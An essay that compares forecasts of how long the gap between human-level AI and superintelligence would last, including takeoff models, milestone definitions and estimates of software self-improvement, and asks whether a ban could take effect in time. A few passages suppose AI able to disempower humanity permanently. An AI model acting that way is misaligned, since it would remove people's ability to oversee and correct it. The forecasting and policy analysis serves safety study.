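# How long between human-level AI and superintelligence, and whether governments could act in that time

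## What the window is, and which milestones mark its ends

The window is the calendar time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Human-level AI does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. Researchers call the rise in capability through and beyond the human level "takeoff", and they disagree about how long it would last. Forecasts of the window's length range from months to decades.

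The length of the window matters to governments because some proposals would have them prohibit superintelligence. If a prohibition takes effect only when superintelligence has arrived or is close, officials must notice its approach, decide what to do and enforce the decision before the window closes. Governments could do this through ordinary politics in ten years, but probably not in six months.

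### When a ban would take effect

The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. More than 71,000 people have signed it, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among its backers. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it. The ban is therefore conditional. In the Institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell,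 a signatory, calls the Statement a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

The Statement prohibits development, but at one sentence it is too short to specify when ordinary AI work becomes development of superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, reads it as covering an action only if the action has a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He adds that the Statement's loudest critics don't expect superintelligence within the next few years, so if they are right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This reading puts the trigger, the event or measurement that brings a restriction into force, very late.

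*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) takes up the same Statement but puts the trigger much earlier. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours a halt. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the prohibition would immediately cover runs of a size that companies have already carried out. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise use them to get more out of the same chips. It aims to stop progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, a milestone that most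 forecasts place before the window opens.

Even "superintelligence" varies in meaning across the campaign's documents. The Statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release describes AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet the press release's standard well before it met the Statement's.

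For a measure whose clock starts at human-level AI, one comparison settles whether it can work. The measure arrives in time only if

window > detection lag + response time.

Detection lag is the time between a capability coming into existence and an authority learning of it. Response time is the time from then until a measure actually stops or limits development. Suppose superintelligence would follow human-level AI by twelve months. If the authority learns of human-level AI after three months and needs eighteen more to halt the work, it is nine months too late. A trigger that comes before human-level AI adds its lead time to the time available, which is why an early trigger is attractive.

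### How AI gets better, and how it might improve itself

Developers raise the capability of AI in two ways: they use more computing power (compute), and they write better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of each chip. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, puts the two into a single quantity:

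effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute.

In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with the software of 2020. Physical compute is itself a product, of the operations a dollar buys and the dollars a developer spends, so for the largest training run

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The three factors multiply, so their growth rates add. A company that doubles its software efficiency, buys chips with 1.5 times the computing power per dollar and triples its budget has nine times the effective compute (2 × 1.5 × 3).

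Davidson assumes that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that later advances in software only reduce the compute needed. Readers who think human-level AI requires an idea nobody has discovered yet will reject that assumption, and for them the question of how much more effective compute is needed has no good answer.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, that a developer can apply a better algorithm to the next model almost immediately, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Once AI does the research, it can find a better algorithm and use it to build a more capable AI, which then looks for the next algorithm, all on chips the company already owns. Progress that accelerates this way without more chips is called a software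 intelligence explosion.

Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if AI's skill as a researcher grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Experiments also need computing power and time, and adding programmers, human or artificial, does not make a training run finish sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that if AI made the coding part of research about a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about five times faster.

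### Four earlier views of the takeoff

The idea of machines that improve machines goes back about sixty years to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, sometimes dated 1965) began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen, because it works equally well whether each generation takes a day or ten years to design.

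The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possible speeds into three in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives his categories: a fast transition from human-level AI takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, a slow one decades or centuries. He drew the lines where they change what people can still do. In the fast case, as a 2020 chapter summary of *Superintelligence* quotes him, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and only preparations already in place count. His model is a fraction:

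rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow after the system reached human level, first because success attracts money and people, and then because the system passes a "crossover" beyond which it contributes most of the effort to improve itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He therefore thought a fast or moderate transition likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

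The weak point is the crossover. In the reading guide's example, if Google makes its search tool 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small takes very long to matter, and a project has to supply a large part of its own inputs before the feedback has much effect. The guide also compares public funding of renewable energy, which surged around 1980, with measures of technical progress in the field, and finds surprisingly little relation between them. That is only one case, and not an especially close analogy. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, objects that no scientific or engineering project moves from clearly subhuman to clearly superhuman results in hours or days. This counts against Bostrom's fast category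 but not his moderate one, which is where most of today's dispute lies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the MIRI researcher most closely associated with the case for a very fast takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recasts the question as how much more cognitive ability a system gains when it invests its ability in improving itself. He borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron's fissions release. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. A small share of those neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had reached the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

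With k below one, an AI's investment in itself soon peters out, since many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each further step. With k slightly above one, AI adds to growth much as people do now, and the world economy speeds up over a period that "gives humans some chance to react". With k well above one, a single system rewrites its software, acquires more hardware and overtakes everyone else. Yudkowsky draws on evolution to defend the last case. He argues that human ancestors did not need exponentially more selection for each gain in intelligence, and that people have never been able to use science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He says he uses the reactor as an illustration, not as an argument by analogy. Nobody has measured k for AI research as it was defined in 2013, and later forecasts differ largely because they use different values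 for its modern successors.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, and people will put it to work. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, far above any recorded rate for the world as a whole. In a later exchange over the essay, Yudkowsky expected no such early acceleration and thought growth could stay near 5% a year until superintelligence takes over. For a government, the two views differ mostly in how much it would see beforehand. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, so it does not guarantee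 a long window.

### The milestones

These authors measure different intervals. Bostrom starts at human level. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, start at near human level and offer two alternative ends, either AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come much later than the first, because it depends on factories and customers as well as on capability. They call a takeoff of some months fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate.

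Davidson defines both ends differently. His takeoff runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so some of a plumber's work counts. "Readily" means that an organisation would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year if it gave them priority. Davidson also distinguishes tasks that AI could perform from tasks it could automate, because automating a task requires enough chips to run a copy for every worker replaced. The 20% threshold corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of added output, a fifth of the half of a $100 trillion world economy that pays for labour. Davidson admits that this threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes,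 such as self-driving vehicles, could carry AI past 5%, and by 50% the world might already have been transformed.

Other forecasters focus on AI research itself, because they expect the acceleration to begin there. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts, starts from the automated coder, an AI that can replace all of an AI company's human coders. Using at most 5% of its compute for this AI, the company could progress as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland's older milestone, the superhuman coder, is harder to meet. With the same 5% of its compute, the company must be able to run thirty AI agents for every human researcher, each thirty times as fast as its best coder. Beyond coding, both forecasts consider research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from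 the results.

| Milestone | What AI can do | Who uses it | Place relative to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% automation | Readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, by 2020 value | Davidson | Before |
| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's whole coding staff | AI Futures Project | Before |
| Superhuman coder | Outdo the company's best coder, 30 times as fast and in large numbers | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Before |
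| Full automation of AI research | Run AI research with no need for human researchers | AI Futures Project, which equates it with its superhuman AI researcher | Usually before; at human level within AI research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher; the older version adds 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers | AI Futures Project; Kokotajlo and Lifland | Usually before; at or above human level within AI research |
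| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | AI Futures Project; Kokotajlo and Lifland, with a stricter version | Uncertain; far above human level within AI research |
| 100% automation | Readily automate all cognitive tasks | Davidson | At |
| High-level machine intelligence | Outperform humans at every task, unaided | Surveys of AI researchers | At or shortly after |
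| Top-expert-dominating AI | Equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | At or shortly after |
| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at about every cognitive task | All of the above, in varying words | After; the end of the window |

The order of some of the milestones is a best guess. For example, an AI company might build a superintelligent AI researcher that is still a mediocre lawyer, or general ability might arrive at almost the same time as research ability. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from AI research skill to general skill very rough.

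For the last row the AI Futures Project has a formula. Place every professional on a bell curve of skill and count in standard deviations from the median. AI is superintelligent when

(AI − best human) = 2 × (best human − median professional)

at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the best human stands four standard deviations above the median, superintelligence stands at twelve. No real population contains a person that far out, so the authors ask the reader to imagine drawing people without limit from the process that produced the real ones. The definition is exact on paper, and it is hard to see how an inspector would apply it. For top-expert-dominating AI they give something closer to a test: given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in today's United States.

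### How the choice of ends changes the answer

Davidson's median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% automation is about three years, but that whole period comes before the window opens. He guesses that the window itself, from human-level AI to superintelligence, would last less than a year, though this was not his main subject.

The choice of starting milestone also changes the length of the window within a single forecast. A window that starts at the automated coder includes the time AI takes to match the best researchers in taste, and then to match experts in every other field. A window that starts at top-expert-dominating AI excludes both periods, so it must be shorter, even with the same assumptions about how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast supposes a superhuman coder in March 2027, and its median dates put superintelligence about thirteen months after that but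 only five months after the superintelligent AI researcher. Their successor model is slower, but starting later shortens the window there too.

Small changes in wording can move the start of the window by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations.

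If an authority can observe the automation of coding, the months between that and human-level AI are real warning time that a law could use. They should be counted as lead time before the window, not as part of it. At the far end of the window, the danger that a ban is meant to prevent may arrive before superintelligence does. Davidson believes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it very likely could also disempower humanity permanently if it had that aim. If he is right, a measure that takes effect just before superintelligence could be too late to prevent this, even though it falls within the window.

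### Why human level has no single date

AI's abilities are too uneven for it to reach human level on one particular day, as the discussion so far assumes. *AISN 65*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter from late 2025, reported on an index of remote-work projects in which the best AI agent could automate only 2.5% of the work, at a time when AI already scored highly on many narrower tests. That figure is a year old and out of date, but it still shows that one reasonable measure can place AI close to human level while another places the same generation of systems far below it.

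If a definition of human-level AI requires "about all" tasks, the date AI meets it depends on the slowest skill. Suppose that AI reaches the professional standard in programming in one year, in legal drafting three years later, and in running a long project four years after that. Under this definition, it becomes human-level only when it can run the long project, and by then it may have been far better than any human programmer for most of a decade. The window would then look short, because AI would have covered much of the distance to superintelligence before the window opened. If human level were dated from the first skill, or from some average, the same history would give a long window.

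No one can say with confidence which skill AI will master last. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. It is one reason they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will also be a superhuman researcher, with no interval between the two.

People also use the terms loosely. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her AI forecasts, calls both ends of the classic definition "very slippery" in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She suspects that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for human-level AI, within a year or two often mean something milder by it. A milder AGI arrives sooner and is further from superintelligence, so their takeoffs look longer than they would under a stricter definition. Two forecasters who expect superintelligence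 on the same date can therefore disagree by years about the length of the window.

Cotra prefers to measure the takeoff by its effects, specifically by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year. On the fast view, that number barely changes while AI improves its own software, then rises sharply. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical industries that supply it, so its effects show up outside the AI companies before AI fully automates science. Davidson considers a similar measure, the time it takes for economic growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is easy to observe, but output may respond late, or hardly at all, while AI capability increases rapidly.

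A statute or treaty that took effect "at human level", with no further definition, would have a starting date open to dispute. Its drafters would have to name something an inspector can check, such as the share of tasks AI can do, a test score, the size of a training run, or how much of a company's research AI does. AI will reach each of these thresholds on a different day.

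## Estimating the window from growth in computing power and research

One way to forecast a takeoff is to estimate how much better AI has to get and divide that by an estimate of how fast it is improving. Davidson does this in his 2023 report, but his median of about three years is for the period leading up to human-level AI. He addresses the window in a separate, much shorter argument.

### How far AI has to go

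The distance in Davidson's model is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 (four orders of magnitude), but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

The evidence for this number is thin. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would put the number at about 100,000. Data on brain size point to a smaller number. Among people, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates this far beyond the data ("heroically", in his word) to estimate that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. An equivalent gain in AI might take only 10 to 100 times more training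 compute.

The brain comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, but AI's abilities are uneven. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forum post about the report, Davidson points out that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate a fifth of today's tasks through its memory and ability to work without tiring, yet remain far from automating the other four fifths. But it is hard to hand over part of a job without reorganising the whole job, so AI that can take over a fifth of the work with little reorganisation may already be nearly good enough to take over all of it.

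### How fast it gets there

Speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, and it is the sum of three growth rates. Davidson expects world spending on AI chips to double about every three years once investors recognise AI's potential, chip performance per dollar to double about every three years at first and then faster, and software efficiency to double about every 2.2 years. Together these come to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. For a while the total is higher, about 0.7, because developers can also devote a growing share of the world's chips to a single training run. The average over the whole distance is about 0.5, so

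time = 4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 a year = 8 years.

This first estimate leaves out any help from AI. It assumes that companies keep building better systems but use them only for demonstrations.

The second stage is a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Modelling investment more carefully and including more bottlenecks lengthens the takeoff to about 12 years. Adding AI's work on chips, software and the wider economy then shortens it to about 5. If AI automates a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, so research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, and with Davidson's guess about how much the unautomated tasks hold back the rest, the factor can reach 1/(1 − x)³. Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, with research going 2 to 8 times as fast at 50% automation and 4 to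 64 times as fast at 75%.

In the third stage, Davidson accounts for his uncertainty about the inputs by running the model 10,000 times with different values (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median takeoff was about 3 years. This is shorter than 5 years partly because the median distance in these runs was only about 2,000, and partly because in some runs AI research was easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code and describes the public version, in which anyone can change the inputs, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

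The table shows the number of years from 20% to 100% automation, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. The middle column is based on a much lower estimate of the computing power needed to train human-level AI, with a median of 10³¹ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, compared with Davidson's own median of 10³⁶.

| Chance that takeoff is shorter | Simulation | Simulation, easier training | Davidson's adjusted view |
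|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson adjusted the simulation's results by eye, which widened the range at both ends. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, to allow for tedious work such as gathering data and for delays in using AI for research.

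If the difficulty of human-level AI stays fixed, a slower takeoff means that useful AI arrives and starts speeding up research earlier. When Davidson shortened the takeoff in the model by two years, full automation came three years later than before. A government therefore can't assume that a slow takeoff means human-level AI will arrive late.

### What newer data would change

Davidson's inputs date from 2023 or before, and newer ones could change the result in either direction. The clearest example is software efficiency. He fitted the model by cautiously assuming that it had been doubling every two and a half years. His post cited faster estimates, 16 months from OpenAI and 10 months from Epoch AI, but these covered only image recognition. If software efficiency doubles every year, it contributes 0.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of the 0.14 in the first-stage calculation, and the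 eight years shrink to between five and six even without any contribution from AI. Davidson estimated that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up the takeoff.

Evidence that human-level AI needs less training than he thought would shorten the takeoff too, as the table's middle column shows.

By contrast, evidence that AI already does a lot of useful work lengthens the estimated takeoff. Davidson redrew the inputs of any run that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI software and chips. This was a reasonable check in 2023, and it removed many of the runs with a long distance to cover. A modeller who thinks AI has since passed those thresholds would have to restore those runs, in which takeoff starts sooner and lasts longer.

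### From human level to superintelligence

Davidson reasons that by the time developers can train human-level AI, they will have enough chips to run very many copies of it. The copies would increase the thinking that goes into AI software more than tenfold. Human researchers alone were doubling software efficiency about once a year, so with ten times the effort the next doubling should take about a month. The number of chips would also be growing quickly, because AI would have been helping to design and manufacture them for some years. He concludes that superintelligence would probably follow in less than a year, unless people deliberately slow down.

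A tenfold increase in effort makes software improve ten times as fast only at first, because each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Davidson expects the accumulated stock of software research to grow by about 25% a year in the run-up to human-level AI. At ten times the effort, the stock would grow by about 250% in a year, to 3.5 times its starting size. In his model, each doubling of the stock produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, so by this rough estimate software would become 3.5^1.25, or nearly 5, times as efficient in that year.

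That is a modest gain, but the 1.25 comes from the cautious assumption about past progress. If software efficiency doubles every year while the stock grows by 25%, each doubling of research must produce about 2.8 doublings of efficiency. The year of tenfold effort then makes software about 33 times as efficient (3.5^2.8). The first doubling takes about six weeks, and the fifth three and a half months.

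Whether 33 times is enough depends on how far superintelligence lies beyond human level, and Davidson's summary of the argument gives no estimate of that distance. His brain comparison allows a crude guess. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, superintelligence is eight standard deviations above the best human if the best human is four above the median. Eight standard deviations of IQ are 120 points, which would take 10 to 100 times more training compute by Davidson's extrapolation. But IQ is not the same as professional skill, and the distance could just as well resemble the one from 20% to 100% automation.

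With the faster returns and effort held at ten times the human level, the window comes out as follows:

| Extra software efficiency needed | Time at tenfold effort |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 months |
| 100 times | 20 months |
| 10,000 times | 10 years |

These times leave out both growth in the number of chips and the effect Davidson considers most important, which is that more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Research effort therefore wouldn't stay at ten times the human level. He thinks this feedback would more likely than not make progress accelerate until the total output of AI thinking had grown by several orders of magnitude. He and Houlden built a separate model of the feedback in 2025.

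He also names several things that could slow the process. Software research may have become much harder by then. Researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments, or for training runs that last months; if each run takes four months, a developer can train only three generations a year. And if human-level AI turns out to need very little training (less than 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms), it could arrive before there are enough chips to run the copies the argument relies on. Davidson still expects superintelligence within a year if these obstacles appear. The simulation partly supports this, since in the median case software efficiency is already doubling about every ten weeks one year before full automation. But he relies on his own judgement to decide where on that curve superintelligence begins.

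### GATE, and growth after full automation

Epoch AI later built a larger model of the same kind, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025). In it, investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises economic output, part of which goes back into AI investment. Davidson assumed how investment would grow, whereas GATE calculates it from how a planner maximising people's consumption over time would divide the world's output. Users can also test policies, such as a cap on the size of training runs.

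GATE's results, like Davidson's, depend heavily on how much more compute full automation needs than partial automation. If the gap is small, AI takes on a large share of tasks soon after it crosses a threshold, but automation can take decades if the gap is large. Erdil and colleagues call the inputs highly uncertain and don't claim to know which case is right.

GATE shows very little about the window because it measures AI's progress by the share of tasks AI can do. Chemistry would count as automated whether AI matched a good chemist or far exceeded every chemist who ever lived. Once the share of tasks reaches 100%, more compute in the model can only make the digital workforce larger and cheaper to run.

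Models of this kind often predict that economic growth levels off after full automation, which does not imply that AI stops improving. Erdil and colleagues want to find out whether growth would still level off in a model where AI also produces new ideas in other fields, such as medicine or materials. Their model, GATE, leaves such ideas out, which may make its estimates of AI's economic effects too low. They left these ideas out because including them makes growth accelerate without limit for many input values, and the model would then need physical constraints, such as energy and waste heat, to give a usable answer.

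### Objections and replies

*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Kannegieter, 2023) makes the most detailed case for longer estimates. Kannegieter accepts the basic loop of investment, automation and faster research, but gives five reasons why it might run more slowly.

The first is training data, which Davidson's model leaves out, though it has inputs for chips and software. Kannegieter expects this data to get worse as AI-written text fills the internet and as publishers, courts and trade unions restrict access to human work. Erdil and colleagues admit the same gap in GATE and say it could make their dates for automation too early. Davidson agreed with the general direction of the objection but replied that AI-generated data might be better than random text from the internet.

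Kannegieter also argues that the AI of the time could not reason abstractly, and that more compute wouldn't fix this. If he is right, progress would stop until someone found a new idea. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to test abstraction, on which people averaged 84% and the best program had reached 31%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the AI model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. AI may still lack some other ability that human-level work requires, but scores on this test are no longer evidence of such a gap.

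Two of the objections concern money and chips. Kannegieter thinks automation will add less to economic output than Davidson assumes, because companies will replace people with AI that is cheaper but worse, and because displaced workers won't all find equally productive jobs. That would leave less money to reinvest in AI. Davidson conceded that his growth assumptions were aggressive and unrealistic, but doubted that this changed the result much, since the share of output invested in AI matters more than the size of the economy. Kannegieter also estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, would delay progress by about 20 months. One commenter replied that new American factories should reduce this risk after about five years.

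The remaining objection, about the value of extra researchers, is the most directly relevant to the length of the window. Ten times as many researchers don't produce ten times as much, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. Davidson accounts for this by raising research effort to the power 0.7, so ten times the researchers count as about 5 times the effort. Kannegieter thinks the research literature supports a much lower power, perhaps 0.1, which would make them count as only 1.26 times the effort. This change alone moves full automation in the model from 2040 to 2045, although a commenter who tried other settings got a delay of two or three years. If the same penalty applied in full to AI researchers, it would also remove most of the tenfold rise behind Davidson's forecast of a window shorter than a year.

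The penalty for duplicated work may not apply in full. One commenter pointed out that if AI writes the code and the same researchers finish twice as fast, the team hasn't grown, so no more work is duplicated. Davidson added that the average quality of human researchers falls as a field expands, while copies of an AI are all equally good. He also observed that a severe penalty makes speed more valuable. A company could avoid the duplication by running fewer copies, each thinking many times faster than a person. The jump in research when AI reaches human level might then be larger than his model suggests. I find the argument about speed the strongest of the replies, though it doesn't help with experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

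Davidson's model assumes that people use each new AI as soon as it exists, which he lists first among its limitations. In his post he guesses that AI might take three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%. If AI remains under human control, he guesses that its actual use might take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. Regulation, caution and resistance from workers would all slow adoption. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies, which can use their own systems for research without persuading any customers. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore do little to lengthen the window, and it could hide AI's progress from anyone who watches economic statistics. Davidson gives a roughly 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

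### When the model is out of its range

Models like these are most useful for the period they were built to describe, in which AI does a growing share of work that people also do. They are less useful for questions about things they don't measure. Davidson notes that his model can estimate when AI could automate 30% of research, but not when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion or aware of its own situation. The arrival of superintelligence is similarly hard to estimate, because the models' scale of tasks ends at human level.

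Another sign is that raising the requirement for the hardest tasks makes the model automate the easiest ones sooner, which makes no sense outside the model. Suppose a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³². Nothing about the easy tasks has changed, but in the model AI now automates 6% of tasks, the point at which Davidson assumes investment surges, about two and a half years earlier. The code calculates the requirements for the easiest tasks from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% of tasks, so widening that gap cuts the FLOP needed to automate the first 5% by a factor of about twelve.

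Physical limits can also invalidate a result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), cited by Erdil and colleagues, found that the time it takes to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. A single figure for effective compute hides this limit because it counts a thousandfold gain from better algorithms the same as a thousandfold gain from more chips.

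The window calculation most clearly exceeds its valid range when it includes the feedback from better software. Suppose research effort starts at ten times the human level and then doubles whenever software efficiency doubles. With 2.8 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, the equations reach infinite efficiency in less than three months. With 1.25, they take about 19 months. No real system can reach infinite efficiency, so something the equations leave out, such as the time experiments take or a limit on how efficient software can be, must slow progress first, and the length of the window depends on how soon that happens.

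## Estimating the window if AI improves its own software

Davidson's 2023 figures go to infinity within months once more efficient software supplies more AI researchers. In later work at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, he and his co-authors tried to find out whether progress on a fixed stock of chips would speed up, and how far it could go before software stopped improving.

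### Why progress could speed up on the same chips

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, supposes that AI can do all the research on AI software and that the supply of chips then stops growing. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that switched its chips from training an AI to running copies of it could have millions of AI researchers. The first ones might think slowly. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and their ballpark figure after automation is every month or two.

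Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on how quickly the research gets harder. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take eight months, at which point efficiency in the toy example is infinite.

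Whether progress fizzles or accelerates depends on whether the research problem gets more or less than twice as hard with each doubling of software. Forecasters express this with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. In the fizzling example r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one about 1.7. The calculations based on Davidson's 2023 report used r values of 1.25 and 2.8, expressed as doublings of efficiency per doubling of research.

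Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems at the time, counting chips and spending as well as software. If r is 3, the four doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

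With doublings this fast, a trigger based only on training compute would soon be out of date. Eth and Davidson think governments would also need to follow the companies' research and test the systems the companies use internally.

### Estimating r from past research

Forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because human researchers have been doubling software efficiency for years. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The best data come from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas of computing run from 0.8, for computer chess, to 3.5. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson get 4 by dividing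 efficiency growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, though they put little weight on this estimate.

All of this evidence comes from a period when researchers had more chips every year. More chips let them run more experiments and try algorithms that work only at a larger scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. Eth and Davidson estimate r at about 1 to 4 before adjusting for the growth in chips and about 0.5 to 2 after.

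Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Image recognition data | 1.4 |
| Smarter AI | A more efficient training method can produce a more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training | Fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools add further gains | 4 |
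| No growth in compute for experiments | Researchers can't keep running more of them | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore | An estimate that allows for this has efficiency doubling every 16 months instead of 9 | 1.7 |
| Harder research by about 2030 | Researchers will have used up many of the easier ideas | 1.2 |

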